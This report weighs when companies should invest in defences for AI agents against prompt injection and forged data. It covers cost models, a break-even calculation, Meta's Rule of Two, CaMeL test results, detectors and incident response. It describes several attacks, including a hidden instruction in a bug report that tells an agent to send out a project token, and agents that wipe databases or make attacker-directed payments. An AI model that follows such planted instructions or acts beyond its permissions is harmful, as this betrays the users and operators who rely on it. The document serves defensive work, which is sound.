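| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, the company that can react buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks than the one that can't. But its return on security spending is higher, at 52.8% compared with 31.2%, because it wastes less money on threats that never appear.

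Even when uncertainty is high, a company that waits should still buy some defences at the start. Böhme and Moore find that a company that can react later buys seven, or three when uncertainty is very high. A company with only one chance to buy gives up, because it can't tell which defences it needs. They also find that when defences need a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain company should buy more of them in advance.

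Attackers can quickly switch methods when a defense blocks one. When British banks began requiring customers to enter a PIN in shops, fraud there fell as expected. Thieves then used cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose far more than the banks had forecast. Attackers who find that agents resist hidden instructions could similarly turn to forged data or malicious packages.

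### Why agents are a harder case

A company can learn only from attacks it notices. In the consultants example, the company discovers its true savings automatically, and in Böhme and Moore's model it sees every attack. Real victims often don't notice attacks, as the Nx theft showed, and hidden instructions may leave almost no trace. A company that can't see attacks gains nothing by waiting, so it first needs to pay for records of what its agents read and do.

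The first attack could also do too much damage for defenders to wait and learn from it. The company in Böhme and Moore's model keeps half of its income for the round after losing $25,000, but a real attack can spread quickly. The Nx attacker reached more than 1,700 users in four hours. Agents that share a model may share its weaknesses, so a campaign could hit many of them before the provider finds a fix.

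Permissions and system designs are usually cheapest to change before people depend on them. A company can easily launch an agent that drafts emails but can't send them. If it lets the agent send emails and removes that permission a year later, it may have to rebuild every process that relies on it. Large companies are adopting agents quickly, so the longer they wait to restrict them, the more they may have to rebuild.

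*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to include spending on secure design before release. The extended model assumes that this spending reduces the defender's uncertainty about flaws and makes attacks more expensive. Restricting an agent's permissions also limits the damage, whichever attack comes first.

Early on, changing an agent's design may also be a better investment than buying a more resistant model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current methods of making models resistant are costly and reduce accuracy, while other design choices might avoid the risk. But design changes can also reduce performance. The strict data-tracking system that stopped forged data more than halved the share of normal tasks that GPT-5.2 completed. Removing permissions that an agent doesn't need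 for its work is the best candidate for early action.

Delaying a security fix sometimes saves almost nothing. Cline left a reported weakness in its GitHub setup unfixed for 39 days, then fixed it in half an hour once the report became public. The economic case for waiting applies to large, irreversible purchases, so it doesn't justify delaying a small repair like this.

A company's own calculation also leaves out the harm to others. Cline's weakness, for example, affected the users who installed its tampered release. Gordon points out that a company pays the full cost of its security but receives only part of the benefit, which encourages it to spend too little. Böhme and Moore warn that their model covers only the defender's private costs, so spending that is rational for one company may be too low for the public.

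### A break-even example

Suppose a company can spend 100 now on protection that would stop any attack during the coming year. Without it, an attack would cost the company 650, including the repair and the protection it would then have to buy. Let p be the probability of an attack during the year.

If a company that gets through the year without an attack will never need the protection, waiting costs 650p on average. Acting now is cheaper when:

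650p > 100, or p > 15.4%

Now suppose the company will have to buy the protection next year anyway, perhaps because a customer or regulator will require it, and that the price will have fallen to 90. Waiting then costs 90 if there is no attack and 650 if there is one. Acting now is cheaper when:

90(1 − p) + 650p > 100, or p > 1.8%

The threshold falls because waiting now saves only 10, instead of possibly saving the whole 100. Most companies will be somewhere between these cases.

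| Chance of needing the protection next year if no attack comes first | Yearly attack probability above which acting now pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 1.8% |

So the decision may depend more on whether the company will keep using the agent than on a precise forecast of attacks. A team trying out an agent for three months can reasonably put off buying expensive protection if the agent has little access. A company that plans to let agents pay its suppliers for years will probably need the protection eventually, so waiting is much harder to justify. If the protection will cost more than 100 next year because existing systems will have to be changed, a company that is certain to need it should buy it now, even if it expects no attack.

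Less effective protection raises the thresholds. If the protection stops only half of attacks, and those that get through still cost 650, the 15.4% threshold doubles to 30.8% and the 1.8% threshold rises to about 4.3%. The example also leaves out any benefit after the first year, which would favour buying the protection now.

### What does a quiet year prove?

Companies may try to estimate p from the lack of known incidents. If an attack has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

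(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 1%.

One company's experience is far too small a sample. By the exact formula, a single year without an attack rules out only attack probabilities above 95%. To lower the bound to the 1.8% threshold, about 170 similar companies would each have to go a year without an attack.

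Even that would be enough only if the companies were independent. If they all use the same model, one hidden instruction might work on all of them or none, and the 170 quiet years would be closer to a single trial.

The medical guide also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If companies noticed only one attack in ten, the bound from 170 quiet years would rise from about 1.8% to 18%, which is above the higher break-even point. If they noticed none, there would be no useful bound. *Missing data as data* illustrates the same problem with a survey about burglaries, where a lack of reports is much stronger evidence when 99% of a city's residents have responded than when only 10% have.

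A low number of attacks in 2026 is weak evidence that attacks will still be rare in 2028, because criminals can change their methods or wait until agents control more money. Drug side effects don't adapt in this way, since a drug doesn't become more dangerous because a trial found it safe.

A lack of known victims is still some evidence that attacks are rare, especially since scans of the web and GitHub also found few serious attempts. This is a good reason to lower an estimate of p for crude attacks on public pages, but a much weaker reason to lower it for private email.

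### Complacency and false alarms

Security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies already read too much into the lack of attacks. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, he borrows sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, the space shuttle's managers had data showing erosion at low temperatures but repeatedly explained it away because earlier flights had succeeded.

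Rehberger sees the same process in companies that let agents act on model output without enough checks. A team takes a temporary shortcut, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. Competition and pressure to cut costs encourage more shortcuts, and eventually nobody remembers why the safeguard existed. He places much of the blame on vendors, which warn that their agents might compromise a user's system but sell them with insecure default settings.

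Rehberger's essay relies on examples and doesn't measure how common this drift is. The comparison with Challenger is also imperfect, since the shuttle's managers had physical evidence of damage from their own flights, while most companies have seen only other people's demonstrations. But he notes that agents have already wiped a production database and formatted hard drives with no attacker involved. A company that has had such an accident knows its agent can do serious damage, even if nobody has attacked the agent yet.

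Complacency also weakens the economic case for waiting. In the models, the company's exposure stays roughly the same while it waits. If employees instead give the agent more access each month, an attack could cost 1,300 rather than 650 by the time it comes, which would cut the threshold from 15.4% to 7.7%.

In a post about the essay, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a prominent case of real economic harm. The tampered Cline release came two months later but did users little harm, so his question is still fair.

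Frequent warnings could make the problem worse if people stop believing them. Some reports have overstated the evidence, as with the Amazon Q attack, whose code couldn't run. Automated alerts carry a similar risk. In the GitHub study, reviewers confirmed only about 3% of the items a language model had labelled as attacks, so a maintainer who received all those alerts would have good reason to ignore them.

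Even an accurate warning can look like a false alarm for years. At a yearly attack probability of 15.4%, the higher break-even point, the chance of four quiet years in a row is about 51%:

(1 − 0.154)⁴ ≈ 0.51

A security team that tells its managers an attack is imminent will therefore often look wrong, even when the spending was justified. Successful protection makes this worse because nobody sees the losses it prevents. The team will keep more credibility if it gives managers a rough probability, explains its assumptions, and says in advance which events would change its advice. For example, a confirmed victim using the same agent should raise the estimate, while another laboratory demonstration of a known weakness usually shouldn't.

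## Which defences are worth putting in place now?

The best early measures limit what a hijacked agent can do, because they still work when attackers change their wording or method. An agent that has no password can't leak one, whether the attacker used hidden instructions or forged data. Systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text also resist attacks well, but they fail to complete many ordinary tasks. Filters and detectors cost little and stop crude attacks, though attackers who can test their texts against a filter usually get past it.

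### Limits on what the agent can do

A company can start by listing the access each agent needs for its task and removing the rest. An agent that summarises email needs to read messages, but not to send, forward or delete them. It also shouldn't run on a machine that holds secrets unrelated to its task. The Nx malware, for example, searched developers' computers for tokens and keys they had stored for other purposes.

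The agent should have its own account instead of using a person's. The company can then tell from its logs which actions were the agent's, and can cancel the agent's access without locking anyone out. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For an agent that makes payments, the finance system could enforce a list of approved recipients as well as a monthly spending limit. The list would have stopped the $3 payments for a fake software licence in Zscaler's test, whereas a limit on amounts alone probably wouldn't have.

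The program can ask a person to approve actions that are too useful to remove but too dangerous to leave unchecked, such as sending money or publishing software. The request should show the exact recipient, amount, file or command. Ordinary code should copy these details from the tool call, because a deceived model may describe the action wrongly. In the forged-data attacks, coding agents justified a malicious command by falsely claiming that a maintainer had recommended it, so the request should also name the real author of the text that prompted the action, taken from GitHub's own records. Approval works best when requests are rare, since someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day will probably approve a harmful one too.

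### One bug report, two agents

Suppose a software project uses an agent to label new bug reports. A powerful version of the agent has a shell, which lets it run any command, and a write token, a credential for changing the project's code. A restricted version receives the report and a list of ten labels, and can only return a label. A separate program holds the credential, checks that the answer is on the list, and applies it. This separation matters on GitHub because permission to add labels also lets the holder comment on issues and close them.

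An attacker files a report that looks ordinary but contains a hidden instruction to copy the project's token to an outside address. Both cases in the table are based on the assumption that the model follows the instruction.

| Step | Shell and write token | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to the hidden text | It requests a command that sends out the token | It has no tool to call, so it can only write the command as its answer |
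| The surrounding program acts | It runs the command | It rejects the answer because it isn't one of the ten labels |
| The attacker continues | Changes the code, or tries to reach the release process | Tries to get a wrong label instead |
| The project recovers | Cancels the token, checks every recent change and may have to warn users | Corrects the label |

The restricted agent can still make mistakes that help an attacker. In the GitHub replay, only one model followed the attacker's instructions, and it applied the attacker's labels in four cases. A wrong label could hide a serious security report or start another automated process. Nakibly and Babo therefore advise projects never to let a model's verdict alone open a security gate.

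Without a shell, though, the agent can't run the program to check whether the bug is real. A project that wants this check could have a maintainer read the report's source text first, then pass it to a second agent that has a shell, on a temporary machine with no secrets.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to check an agent's design. It concerns three properties:

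- **A:** The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** The agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, meaning a period of work that starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent should have supervision, such as a person's approval. The powerful labelling agent has all three properties, while the restricted one has only A and C.

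Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with an instruction to forward the user's private messages. The attack works only if the spam reaches the model (A) and the assistant can read the inbox (B) and send mail (C). A developer can block it by limiting the assistant to messages from trusted senders, running it in a test environment without private data, or having a person check drafts to anyone but trusted recipients.

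An agent's permissions can also change during a session. Meta describes an agent that researches a topic on the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Malicious text from the web may still be in the agent's context when it reads the private data, so the restriction must come first. It must also last for the rest of the session, or the agent could send the data out later.

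Meta says the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of attacks, but it published no test results. The claim is reasonable where ordinary code blocks an action, but it is difficult to identify all of an agent's abilities. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, seemed to lack C until EchoLeak got data out through an image. "Trusted" input can also be dangerous if an attacker takes over a colleague's email account.

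Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that requiring human approval shifts the burden to users, an approach it says is known to fail. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning blindly, and that some popular uses, such as background agents, don't fit the rule well. It also doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as a false statement in a summary. The rule is still a good early measure, because a developer can apply it in an afternoon to an agent that nobody depends on yet.

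### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but controls how they interact. It builds on Willison's idea of having one model plan and another read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to the system, describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, Julie.

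1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an instruction in the notes can spoil the summary but can't make the model send an email.
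4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the developer's policies. If Julie isn't allowed to read the notes, it can block the message.

The planning model never reads the attacker's text, so that text can't add a step to the plan. Because this protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, it should stay effective longer than a filter.

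In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents that pass work to each other. They ran 949 attack cases against each of five models, without any policies in step 5.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
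| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. A company using GPT-5.5 would therefore get fewer tasks completed and, in this test, no benefit. But the attacks came from a fixed collection, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may not resist attackers who adapt. A company with a strong model would use CaMeL mainly to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

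All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and asked another agent to send a summary to Julie. The database contained a malicious instruction, which the coordinating agent copied into its request. The receiving agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner added an email to the attacker. The researchers blocked this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, which lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

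### Why false data is harder to stop

CaMeL's plan can be sound while the data in it is false. If the plan is to pay the amount on a bill, an attacker who changes the bill doesn't need to add a step. Only the labels and policies can prevent this, and they account for much of CaMeL's cost. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* compares several defences against forged data, using GPT-5.2:

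| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random strings in the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL let 25.0% of these attacks through without policies and 23.1% with its normal policies, which hardly helped because a bug removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted data. The two less demanding defences in the table prevented about half of the attacks and reduced function by only a few points. They are probably the better choice for most companies today.

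*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. With CaMeL's policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 model. Turning the policies on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks. The researchers say their own system, Randori, protects nearly as well without this drop in completed tasks, but other teams would need to confirm that.

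Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to prepare for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long plans with many alternatives. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when any of five attempts could count as success, and 28% on the first attempt. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

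CaMeL also works badly for tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. One benchmark task is to read a file and do exactly what it says. In the *LLMbda Calculus* tests, the planner wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file requested, which gave an attacker control again. CaMeL therefore makes most sense for valuable, predictable work, such as paying regular suppliers, and would restrict a general office assistant too much.

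### What filters, detectors and training can do

Detectors, which read incoming text and flag likely attacks, can help against the crude, repetitive instructions that scans of the web have found. But in the forged-data study, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed every forgery and flagged only 326 of 935 ordinary planted instructions (35%). Another tool, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, flagged 14 of the forgeries but gave the right reason for only one, so a person reviewing its warnings would usually have looked in the wrong place.

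Attackers can also adapt by sending a text, seeing whether the detector flags it, then changing the text and trying again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an automated search of this kind that also received the detector's confidence score. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors, including Google's Model Armor. People in a competition found hundreds of successful attacks too. Making the detectors stricter would have caused many more false alarms.

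Other methods change how the model receives outside text. "Spotlighting" marks it as untrusted, and "sandwiching" repeats the user's request after it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tested both against a strong automated attacker, which succeeded 99% of the time against spotlighting, 95% against sandwiching and 100% with no defence. The attacker knew how each defence worked, so these rates are a worst case. A criminal who sends one text to thousands of unknown agents can't learn nearly as much about their defences.

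The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that model training has improved resistance more than these methods have. Customers get this protection by choosing a newer model, but the model still decides whether to follow an injected instruction. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in over 20,000 attempts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked used ordinary code to check each answer before it reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that a developer can specify in advance, such as passwords, but is less useful for a confidential document that nobody thought to list.

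False alarms limit detectors even when attackers don't adapt. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. At the overall GitHub rate of one attack in 3.3 million items, it would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. For the most frequently attacked project, with one attack in about 2,400 items, it would raise only two or three. A detector is therefore more useful for automatically blocking items sent to a heavily targeted agent than for alerting everyone.

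Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some that controlled the agent's actions tripled its running cost or refused tasks too early. A company should use the filters that its provider includes, but it shouldn't give an agent more permissions just because a filter is on.

### Removing hidden text by author

Most hidden text meant for agents on GitHub is harmless, so Nakibly and Babo recommend that a project remove only what outsiders write and keep what its members and bots write. The project then doesn't have to judge whether hidden text is malicious.

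The filter has to run before any of the report reaches the model. Ordinary code fetches the report and looks up the author's role in GitHub's records rather than in the report's text, where an attacker can forge it. If the author is an outsider, the code deletes the hidden parts and passes the rest to the model.

A filter that checks only the author would also delete the hidden guidance that GitHub copies from a project's own forms into outsiders' reports, so the filter should keep any hidden text that matches the form.

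This would have removed nearly all the attacks by outsiders in the study. Of the 43 attacks, 30 came from accounts that didn't own the project; 29 of those accounts had no connection to it, and the other no longer exists. The remaining 13 came from project owners' accounts, including the 11 issues meant to collect stars from visiting agents. A coding agent working on someone else's project should therefore treat even the owner as an outsider.

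The same check protects the hidden markers that agents use to coordinate. An agent should accept an "approved" marker only from an account with the authority to approve, or better, read approval from a status that only maintainers can set. Author checks don't help against instructions in a visible title, or against an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account.

### Noticing an attack and recovering from it

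An operator needs a record of what the agent read, which tools it called and what they returned. The record should be stored where the agent can't change it, because a hijacked agent with a shell could delete local files. The Nx attacker deleted the records of the run that stole the publishing token. Since the record may contain private messages, it also needs its own access limits and a deletion date.

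The US government's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) suggests placing "canaries" where an agent has no reason to go, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents, but this advice is useful here too. A canary could be a fake password that raises an alarm when someone uses it. It gives few false alarms and works however the attacker hijacked the agent.

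To switch off an agent, the operator has to stop new tasks, end those already running and cancel the agent's credentials. Cancelling them is much easier if each agent has its own. The last step is to try the old credentials and confirm that they fail. Cline skipped this, so it didn't notice that it had deleted the wrong token. A team should practise the whole procedure on a working day, when it can also find out which business processes stop. The agencies advise checking, before an agent is restarted, that the monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work.

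A company can keep a list of approved add-ons and install only versions it has chosen. Waiting a day before installing routine updates would have avoided the tampered Nx and Cline releases, which were available for about four and eight hours respectively. But attackers tried to exploit Langflow within 20 hours of its flaw becoming public, so a day's delay can be too long for a security fix. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates but install fixes for announced flaws at once. Keeping agent software off the public internet gives the company more time to install those fixes.

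### What only providers and governments can do

Customers cannot make some fixes themselves, such as Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak or the retraining of a model. If one company reports a malicious email, its provider could also search for the same text elsewhere, where its privacy terms allow, and warn other customers.

Shared reports would do the most to address the lack of confirmed victims, but the new US practices partly leave out hijacked agents. These practices encourage organisations to report "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection therefore fall outside the definition. A company may still have to report a hijacking under ordinary cybersecurity rules, but the report may not record that an agent was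 involved. The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

NIST's other work on agent security is still mostly at the stage of consultations, drafts and plans:

- Its requests for comments on agent security and agent identity had deadlines of March 9 and April 2, 2026, according to the compliance company Captain Compliance. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative behind them could eventually influence what buyers require from suppliers.
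- MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, which should include hijacked agents. NIST may also update its advice on logs.
- Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft from November, sets out common terms for attacks and countermeasures. Common terms would make incident reports easier to compare.

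The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents from September 11, 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the fuller notice. The reports go to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

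A missing login check in commercial agent software would easily fit these rules if attackers were exploiting it. A hidden instruction is a harder case, because the maker could argue that the weakness belongs to language models in general and not to its product. The Act also requires only the maker to report, not a company that just uses the agent, and the public may not see the reports. The Act could still give the authorities an early count of exploited flaws in agent software, which nobody has now.

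Faster reporting doesn't help if a company ignores warnings from outside, as Cline did with Khan's report. The Act's main requirements, which apply from December 2027, include a contact address for reports of flaws and a policy for handling them. Agent makers could adopt both now at little cost.

### What to do at each stage

The order below is based on cost and durability, so limits on permissions come first. Measures that remove useful functions can usually wait until there is evidence of real victims. Coding agents and agents that make payments should get each defence one stage earlier than other agents, since attackers already target them. A company that is sure to need a protection later may also be better off buying it early, as the break-even example showed.

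| Stage | Measures |
|---|---|
| Now | Remove unneeded permissions and secrets. Give each agent its own account. Require approval for payments, publishing and messages to new recipients. Apply the Rule of Two to new agents. Filter outsiders' hidden text on GitHub. Keep protected logs, test the off switch, control add-ons and patch quickly. |
| First signals, such as a confirmed victim with a similar agent | Search old logs for the same attack. Apply the Rule of Two to existing agents. Replace long-lived credentials. Try CaMeL or a similar system on agents that make payments. |
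| Routine attacks | Use strict separation for agents that pay or publish, and accept the lost function. Stop other agents from acting on strangers' content without approval. Have staff ready to respond at any hour. |
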